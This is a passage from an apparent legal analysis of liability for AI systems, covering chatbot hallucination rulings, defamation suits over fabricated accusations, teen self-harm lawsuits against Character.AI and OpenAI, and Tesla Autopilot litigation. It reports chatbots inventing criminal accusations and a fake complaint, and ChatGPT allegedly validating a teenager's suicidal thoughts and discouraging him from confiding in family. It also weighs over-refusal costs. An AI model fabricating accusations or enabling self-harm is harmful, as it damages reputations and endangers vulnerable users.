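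The court published a summary of its decision, but the full judgment was still not public in February 2026. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons give a detailed English account in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026).

On the promise, the court held that only people and organisations can make a legally binding declaration of intent under Chinese law, so the chatbot could not make one for itself. It could not make one for its developer either, because it was not the developer's agent, representative or messenger, and nobody had shown that the developer had set it up to offer compensation. The court added that a user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer as the developer's commitment. Under this reasoning, a court could reach a different result if a company sets up a chatbot to quote its prices or approve its refunds,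 because the company is then using the chatbot to communicate its own decisions.

The court also held that the chatbot's output was a service, which China's strict liability rules for defective products do not cover, so Liang had to prove fault. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, report the court's reasons: generative AI has no specific purpose, nobody can practically test it against a quality standard, the provider cannot foresee or control each answer, and the answers are not usually dangerous. The court also feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. Some early American rulings in self-harm lawsuits have leaned toward treating chatbots as products. The court's argument about testing is weaker for narrower tools, such as those for legal research, whose error rates researchers have measured. Oddly, the argument would also keep an industry under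 the lighter, fault-based form of liability if it never agreed on how to measure quality.

On fault, the court held that a developer must screen strictly for illegal content but need not guarantee that everything else is accurate. It must also tell users about the system's limits and use industry-standard technical safeguards, so that the system is at least as reliable as the market average. Stricter duties apply to services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship.

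The developer met these duties. It displayed notices about AI-generated content on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently in the chat interface. It had completed the security filings and assessments that the state requires for such models, and it gave the court evidence of several layers of security and reliability safeguards. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG cites retrieval-augmented generation as one technical measure that has helped Chinese providers defend against such claims, although retrieval only reduces false statements and does not eliminate them.

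Finally, the plaintiff had not proved any loss. The false information had not affected his later decisions, and the promise could not establish a loss because it did not bind the company.

### Why the airline paid and the developer did not

| | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Hangzhou judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the chatbot | An airline, on its own website | The developer of a general-purpose chatbot |
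| What the chatbot got wrong | The airline's own refund rule | A fact about a university |
| What the user did as a result | Bought two full-price tickets | Nothing that the court could identify |
| Evidence of precautions | None | Notices, state filings, technical safeguards |
| Loss proved | $650.88 (Canadian) | None |

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Liang would probably have lost in British Columbia as well, because negligent misrepresentation requires reliance and loss. Moffatt might have won in Hangzhou, where an airline with no evidence of its precautions would have struggled to show reasonable care. Rivers also based Moffatt's award on a careless statement rather than a binding promise, although the sum was close to the discount that the chatbot had described.

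Reliance and loss are enough to explain the results, but the type of company matters for future cases. An airline has a limited number of fare rules and knows the right answers, so its staff can test the chatbot on every rule, in many different wordings, before release and after each update. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't check its answers about every campus of every university. Customers also have better reason to trust a company about its own terms than about somebody else's. If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT about Air Canada's refunds, the airline would have had a good defence because it hadn't made the statement. OpenAI could have used the arguments that succeeded in Hangzhou.

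Harder cases lie in between, such as a travel agency whose chatbot answers questions about the rules of 200 airlines. The agency does not write those rules, but it chose to answer questions about them and earns money from the bookings. Rivers's reasoning would probably apply to the agency, because the customer is relying on the agency's own website. But with so many rules to cover, the agency could more easily argue that it took reasonable care despite an occasional mistake.

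### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Moffatt and Liang chose to use the chatbots that misled them, but a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used it. They may not learn of the accusation until a customer or employer has read it. People accused this way usually sue for defamation, which covers false statements to others that damage someone's reputation. In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person can usually win by proving negligence.

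Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights commentator, sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that ChatGPT at first failed to produce a summary and then generated a fictitious one in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* adds that, according to Walters, ChatGPT then supplied the full text of an invented complaint with the wrong case number.

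The court refused to dismiss the claim in January 2024. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three reasons, each enough on its own to decide the case.

The output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the claimant. Riehl had seen OpenAI's general warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. The think tank AEI reports that ChatGPT had also told him it could not open the link he had provided and had no information from the period when the lawsuit began. He established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

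Walters also failed to prove fault. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about others. Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, since that would amount to strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. As a public figure, he would have had to prove actual malice in any case. He also did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company's efforts to prevent errors led the industry.

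Lastly, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The court treated OpenAI's warnings as evidence both of what Riehl would believe and of the company's care. But Cason never had to decide what a general warning achieves on its own. If the reader had been a loan officer with no experience of ChatGPT who then refused Walters a mortgage, the first ground would have been much weaker and the third would have disappeared. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) described the decision as resting on narrow grounds. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the claim was so bad that the opinion offers only limited lessons. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice: as the largest company in the field, it more or less sets that practice, while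 smaller developers may be unable to afford it. The Hangzhou court's "market average" has the same weakness, because a whole industry can be careless.

### *Wolf River Electric v. Google*

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has much of what Walters lacked. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told it that they had backed out after searching Google and reading that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, and sued Google in a state court in March 2025.

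The complaint alleges that none of the sources Google cited contained the accusation. It also describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the reports were false. The company estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested these figures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears to be a private claimant with evidence of lost business.

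No court has yet decided whether Google is liable. The latest reported ruling concerns only which court should hear the case. Google moved it to a federal court in June 2025, but on 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota state court because Google had acted too late. Google had 30 days to move the case after learning that the claim exceeded $75,000, but it waited 87 days after receiving a letter that put the losses at $24.7 million.

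### When a general warning should protect a company

Most chatbots carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. The best argument for giving this notice legal weight is that no developer can yet eliminate false statements. If every false statement created liability, as Cason noted, even a careful company could not offer a language model, and users would lose a tool that is right far more often than it is wrong. The user also knows what the answer is for, while the company does not. Someone settling a bet can accept an error that someone signing a contract can't, and a warning prompts the one signing the contract to check.

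But the person harmed by a false accusation never saw the warning and had no chance to check anything. The same notice also appears on true and false answers, so it does not help readers tell them apart. Suppose that a chatbot's statements about businesses are right 95% of the time. A reader who knows this and reads that an installer cheated its customers should still think the accusation is probably true, and even a one-in-five chance would be a good reason to hire somebody else. Wolf River's customer allegedly left even after the chief executive specifically denied the accusation, so small print would hardly have made a difference. A notice costs almost nothing to display. If it were a complete defence, companies would have less reason to pay for better accuracy, and, as Goldman observes, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless.

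Courts since *Walters* have been reluctant to dismiss a case early because of a disclaimer. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in the Delaware Superior Court, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools produced 22 false outputs about him, including accusations of sexual assault. Google relied on *Walters* and on its disclaimers. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the claim in July 2026 because the court had no evidence of what the disclaimers said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. The ruling is little guide to whether Starbuck will win, because at this stage the court had to accept even an allegation based on a Google chatbot's "admission" that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

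A federal court in Illinois took a similar approach in September 2026 in a claim by James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative. Keene alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google had argued that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts. This argument is awkward for Google, which puts the summaries at the top of its search page, where they are useful only if people believe them. The judge treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

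A regional court in Munich went further in May 2026 and held Google directly liable. AI Overviews had accused two publishing companies of luring customers into subscription traps and billing them for services after phone calls that never took place. UTS (2026) reports that a warning notice behind the mistake was about a different company. Google compared itself to a search engine, which under German case law is liable for other people's content only if it fails to act on notice of an obvious violation. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the judges disagreed because Google's system had composed the text and some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages, so the publishers had nobody else to sue. The court found the AI label inadequate because casual readers take a summary as a complete answer, much as they do a newspaper headline.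 The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Foo's (2026) *Google to challenge German ruling* reports that Google said in June it would appeal.

A sensible rule would treat a general warning as evidence of what a reader could reasonably believe, not as a defence in itself. The warning should matter most when the user bears the loss, the question is outside the company's own business and the answer is easy to check, as it was for Liang. It should matter very little when a company misstates its own terms. Advertising can also undo a warning. Dai and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a seller promoted a car's automatic emergency braking, while the manual said the system only assisted the driver. The court still found that the system fell short of the safety consumers could reasonably expect.

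Specific warnings deserve more weight than general ones. ChatGPT's message that it could not open Riehl's link gave him a reason to doubt that particular summary. The Hangzhou court also requires developers to display a prominent warning at the appropriate moment, in addition to a standing notice, when a professional question affects someone's safety or property.

For third parties, the most practical test of liability is whether the company had been told about the false statement. Once someone has reported a particular statement, the company can no longer treat it as an unknown error covered by a general warning. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that a company that fails to take prompt and reasonable steps after such a report could be liable even under the actual malice standard. He would also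 let private claimants recover proven losses caused by negligent design, which would help a business like Wolf River that lost customers before it knew why. In the Munich case, the publishers complained on 2 February 2026, and a search eight days later still returned much the same claims.

Correcting the fault may be difficult, because a model can repeat the same falsehood in different words or replace it with another. Keene says he first complained in May 2025, but he alleges that in June 2026 AI Overviews again described him as serving a life sentence, and that in September 2026 it called him a former "drug-dealing kingpin". Blocking every answer about a person would also remove true information. But Google could stop showing AI summaries for searches on that person's name and leave the ordinary results in place, at least until it finds a better fix.

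## Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Families who have sued chatbot companies over suicides object to how a product behaved during months of conversation with someone who was unwell, whereas defamation claims concern only particular false statements. The families rely mainly on product liability law, and none of the leading cases has reached a verdict.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

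Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as celebrities or fictional figures. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, became withdrawn and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as its two founders and Google.

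This account comes from Garcia's complaint, as summarised in the *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway was ruling on the defendants' motion to dismiss, so she made no findings about what happened to Sewell. In May 2025 she let most claims proceed, including strict liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law usually requires physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct was not directed at Garcia.

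The defendants argued that the app was a service. Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas, images or words as products, but held that an app can be one if the claim is about how it works. She relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the distracting design of the company's app. Garcia complained about both the content of the chats, which included sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and the app's design. She said that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, could not exclude indecent material and gave its characters human mannerisms, such as saying "Uhm". Conway held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from the ideas it expresses.

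The distinction will be hard to apply at trial. Conway herself reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. By that logic, a lawyer could trace almost any harmful sentence to a design choice, since somebody decided how to train and filter the model. A jury would also struggle to separate the effect of a character's human manner from the effect of what it said.

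Commentators disagree about how much Conway decided. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reported that a chatbot is a product under Florida law, that its outputs are not protected speech and that Google's involvement makes it liable. All three statements overstate the ruling. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* slightly understates it by describing the product question as still open. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) gives the most accurate short summary, which is that the app is a product so long as the defect arises from its design. Even that holding has weak support. Conway cited the 2024 opinion on the dating app Grindr, but she noted in a footnote that it was only a recommendation, which no judge had adopted when the parties ended the case.

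Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' First Amendment right to receive information. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected, but had not explained why words that a language model strings together communicate anyone's ideas. In a 2024 case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful, and Conway drew on that question.

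The claims against Google also survived. A component supplier can be liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier takes a substantial part in building it into a product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model at Google, which then supplied technology and essential computing power. She also alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot of theirs, citing its safety policies, and that its staff had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a system's output. Conway held that, if so, Google might have known that the product was defective, and she allowed a claim that it had aided the wrongdoing. She added that Google would not be a component supplier if the startup had merely used similar technology that Google had made public.

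According to George Mason University (2026), the court refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early. Mondaq reports that the case later settled before any ruling on the merits. No appeals court reviewed the order, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the San Francisco cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for strict liability, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims.

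The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the Raine family's lawyers at Edelson PC, blames several features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used: it remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, agreed with him too readily, kept prompting him to continue and was available at all hours. The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update that it withdrew in late April 2025, so the update is not part of their evidence.

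The complaint also describes changes to OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT about self-harm. In 2022 the company told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss the subject. In May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI told it not to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, according to the Raines, OpenAI removed the subject from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. TIME quotes the first two versions from OpenAI's guidelines, so there is little doubt about their wording. The Raines say that OpenAI made the changes because it wanted people to spend more time with the product, but this motive is disputed.

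The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing in 2024 to keep up with Google and other competitors, and overrode recommendations to delay the launch. Proving this would support the negligence claim, since a careful company would presumably have finished its tests, but it would matter less for strict liability. They would still need to show that longer testing would have revealed the danger. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy even a year later, so extra weeks of the same tests might have found nothing.

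On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted a request to coordinate twelve cases, including *Raine*, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. Of the seven parties who asked for coordination, four were suing over the deaths of relatives and three over harm to themselves. Another of the twelve cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Coordination lets one judge manage the exchange of evidence and rule on common questions, but each claimant must still prove what happened in their own case.

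The order paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge was appointed. *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in March that the state's Judicial Council had agreed to coordinate the first ten. As of early December 2026, no trial date had been reported, nor any ruling on whether ChatGPT was defective or caused any of these deaths. A federal case could answer these questions sooner. In April, a judge refused to pause a suit by Soelberg's estate while the state cases continue, according to *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026).

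### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to OpenAI, Adam told the chatbot that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. In a statement published by MLex as *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), it added that Adam had told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people around him.

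OpenAI also blames misuse, arguing that its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. According to a news report, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company accused Adam of trying to get around its safeguards and argued that other people had failed to respond to his distress. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

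OpenAI gave the court fuller chat records under seal, so the public cannot check either side's selection of chats. The figure of 100 referrals is also hard to interpret without knowing how many chats concerned self-harm. The Raines allege that Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April 2025. If most were about homework, 100 referrals might cover nearly every dangerous moment, but if hundreds concerned self-harm, ChatGPT may have missed most of those moments, or suggested help and then continued the conversation. The referrals could also count against OpenAI, because they suggest that the system had detected the danger.

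The argument that the user misused the chatbot looks weaker than the others. American product liability law generally requires a maker to guard against misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI expected users to talk about suicide, so it wrote rules for those conversations. A ban in the terms of use is also unlikely to deter a teenager in crisis. Misuse could still reduce the damages if a jury assigned part of the fault to the user.

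### Whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI has contested this point most directly in lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one of the victims sued in May 2026. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information relevant to the attack. In an earlier motion, the company argued that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026, it asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a criminal's misuse of facts does not make a chatbot liable.

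Conway's distinction gives OpenAI a better argument in the shooting cases than in *Raine*. If the complaint is that ChatGPT supplied facts, the harm came from its content, and courts have long refused to treat the information in a book as a product. The Raines also complain about information, but they can point to the memory feature, the prompts to continue and the instruction to stay in the conversation, which have no equivalent in a book. The shooting victims' families would do better to focus on whether ChatGPT should have detected a developing threat and ended the exchange, which is a question about design.

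A broader argument for treating chatbots as products is that their makers design them centrally and supply them to millions of people, much as a factory does. The maker can change the design, which users cannot inspect. However, a chatbot composes a new answer for each person, which is more like an adviser's work, and a court in Hangzhou classified chatbot output as a service for related reasons. Neither comparison fits entirely. Treating the software as a product and its advice as a service is a reasonable compromise, but it only helps if the two can be separated.

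The families may not need to show that a chatbot is a product, because negligence applies to services too. Conway let the negligence claim proceed because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. To prove negligence, however, the families would need OpenAI's internal test results and emails.

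### Defect and a safer design

California, where the coordinated cases will be heard, allows an injured person to use either the consumer-expectations test or a version of the risk-utility test. Under the second test, once the person shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That rule would help the families, since OpenAI has most of the evidence about those benefits and risks.

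One safer design is the 2022 rule, under which ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm, and another is to end such conversations automatically. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines argue that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. If they are right, OpenAI can hardly argue that blocking conversations about self-harm is impossible.

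Blocking would mainly burden users who are not in danger. To take hypothetical figures, if one conversation in 1,000 involved a person in real danger, and a filter stopped 95% of those and 1% of the rest, then out of 100,000 conversations it would stop 95 involving someone in danger and 999 others. About nine in ten of the people it cut off would be users such as novelists, nurses and grieving relatives. Most would lose only some time. But a refusal could also harm the people in danger, if they feel rejected or turn to a less careful chatbot. That risk is the best defence of OpenAI's 2024 instruction to stay in the conversation.

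The need to keep a user in conversation doesn't justify everything the Raines allege, because a chatbot can keep talking without giving dangerous information. ChatGPT could refuse any practical detail about self-harm, keep offering support and, if the user is a child, alert a parent. OpenAI's own guidance already forbade the model to enable self-harm. The Raines maintain that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", which suits a design-defect claim. OpenAI could reply that any answers enabling self-harm broke its rules, but it would then be admitting that its product had malfunctioned with a vulnerable child.

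### Why average safety scores may not settle a case

OpenAI may rely on test results to show that its design was reasonable. Many safety tests score a model's replies to short prompts, while a jury has to judge one relationship that may have lasted thousands of messages. If each reply to a distressed user is safe with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply among n is:

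1 − sⁿ

| Replies | Chance of an unsafe reply if 99.5% are safe | Chance if 99.9% are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 14% | 3% |
| 300 | 78% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Each reply depends on the earlier conversation, so one bad reply can make others more likely. An average failure rate can then hide where the failures are. If a test has 990 short conversations with a 0.2% failure rate and ten long ones with a 40% failure rate, the product would still be expected to pass about 99.4% of the test.

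A long conversation can also be harmful even if a grader would accept every reply in it. Telling someone once that their feelings make sense is ordinary kindness, but doing so every night for months while they withdraw from friends and family may be dangerous. Testers have to score whole conversations to detect this.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long ones. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that the model was over 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations, chosen because failure was likely. Nearly one in 20 such conversations could still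 go wrong, and the share would be higher if the figure counts individual replies. All these figures are for newer models than the one Adam used.

Such scores are still useful evidence. A poor result that OpenAI had seen before a death would help prove negligence, and a good one would help show that the company took care. But a jury could find that a product treated a particular user much better or worse than its average score suggests.

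### Causation

Causation is the hardest step for the families to prove because suicide usually has several causes. Under California law, a product must have been a substantial factor in a death, but it need not be the only cause. Earlier suicidal thoughts therefore don't defeat the claim by themselves, and a dangerous design may harm vulnerable people most. But Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do make it more plausible that he would have died even without ChatGPT, and no experiment can show what would have happened.

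The Raines rely partly on timing. They allege that after the February 2025 change, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. This is consistent with their theory, but also with his condition worsening for other reasons and leading him to use ChatGPT more. The content of the chats would be better evidence. If ChatGPT talked him out of seeking help he had said he wanted, a jury could more easily conclude that it changed the outcome.

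American courts have also traditionally treated a suicide, or a crime by somebody else, as an independent act that can break the chain of causation. The families answer that the act does not break the chain when it is the risk a safer design would have guarded against. This argument is harder to make in the shooting cases, because the gunman decided to kill other people and could perhaps have found the same facts elsewhere.

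### Free speech and Section 230

Conway left the First Amendment question for later, and the case settled before she answered it. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticises her analysis as cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The same argument is now before the court in the shooting cases. One victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

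The families' evidence could strengthen this defence. If they prove that OpenAI decided how ChatGPT should talk about suicide, its answers will look more like a human choice about what to say, which Justice Barrett thought might be missing. People also have an interest in receiving information, whoever or whatever wrote it. But a court could require age checks or limit the memory feature without judging any opinion ChatGPT expresses. A rule about what ChatGPT may say to someone in distress would be harder to defend.

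OpenAI also claims protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, according to the news report *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It protects a social network when a user posts a libel, for example, but it does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating the content.

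The Section 230 defence looks weak because ChatGPT writes its own replies. OpenAI can argue that the replies derive from users' prompts and other people's text in the training data, but a human author also learns from other people's writing. The defence would be stronger if ChatGPT had only quoted a web page. Conway's order in *Garcia* does not discuss Section 230.

### State lawsuits and the AI LEAD Act

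State governments have begun to sue under laws that avoid some of these difficulties. In 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman personally. The state treats ChatGPT as a defective product and accuses the company of deceptive trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made children dependent on it. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state has asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by third parties. Texas then sued, alleging that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's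 *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

A deceptive-practices claim concerns what the company told the public. If OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while knowing that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, a state might win without proving that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. The state would still have to identify misleading statements, and a penalty paid to the state would not compensate a victim's family. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the Florida suit, whether or not it succeeds, to serve as a model for other claimants and give lawmakers ideas about what they might prohibit.

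Congress could settle whether chatbots are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could all bring claims. Families would no longer have to distinguish an app from its words to show that they were suing over a product, but they would still have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A statute cannot override the First Amendment, so companies could still argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech.

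## Driver-assistance systems and driverless cars

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance software was defective and had contributed to a fatal crash, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. No jury has yet decided whether a chatbot was defective. Vehicle makers must report crashes and safety defects to a federal regulator, so outsiders know far more about how driverless cars fail than about how chatbots do.

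### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal, and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

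Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, so McGee was still the driver and had to watch the road. The system combined adaptive cruise control, which matches the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with collision warnings and steering that kept the car in its lane. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that his conduct, rather than a defect, had caused the crash.

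Benavides's family and Angulo accepted that McGee had been careless. They argued that Tesla's design was defective because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not built for and did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately because its marketing contradicted the cautions in its manual. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the family's lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people. Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed a manufacturing-defect claim before the trial, so the trial concerned how Tesla had designed and sold every car of this kind.

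The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the losses at $129 million, and in Florida each party generally pays only its own share. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, so more than four-fifths of the award against Tesla was punishment for its conduct.

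In February 2026, Bloom refused Tesla's request to set the verdict aside, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla had objected to the jury hearing Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, but Electrek (2026) agrees with Bloom that the jury could hear them, since Tesla had used those claims to sell the feature. Electrek also reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

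Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026. The punitive award looks like the most vulnerable part. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury blamed the driver most. The second point is weak, because a company can behave badly and still be less to blame than a driver who wasn't looking. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the verdict reversed or the punitive award cut to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, but $387 million, too high to reduce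 the award, if it were based on the full $129 million.

For other makers, the liability finding matters more. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict creates a duty to adopt features not standard in the industry. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, a maker could defend a weak safeguard by showing that its competitors had nothing better, much as OpenAI relied on industry practice in *Walters*.

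Tesla has settled at least two other cases since the verdict. One concerned a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2023 involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving system (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). The other concerned a car that hit a parked fire truck the same year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Settlements set no precedent, so the dozens of similar cases that Electrek mentions still depend heavily on the appeal.

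### When no customer is driving

The Miami jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to a driver, but a driverless service has no driver to share the blame. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. It is both developer and deployer, because it develops the software, owns the cars and decides where they may go. A jury could still blame another motorist or a pedestrian, but it would have little reason to blame a passenger for looking at a phone.

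Most of the arguments in *Benavides* would also disappear, because the car has no driver who could be misled by the system's name or whose attention a sensor should have checked. The dispute would instead be about how well the car drove. An injured pedestrian could sue Waymo for negligence and ask the jury to hold it to the standard of a careful human driver. A product liability claim is less certain because Waymo sells rides, not cars. The pedestrian might have to argue that the software is a product even though Waymo never sells it to passengers.

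### How often Waymo's cars crash

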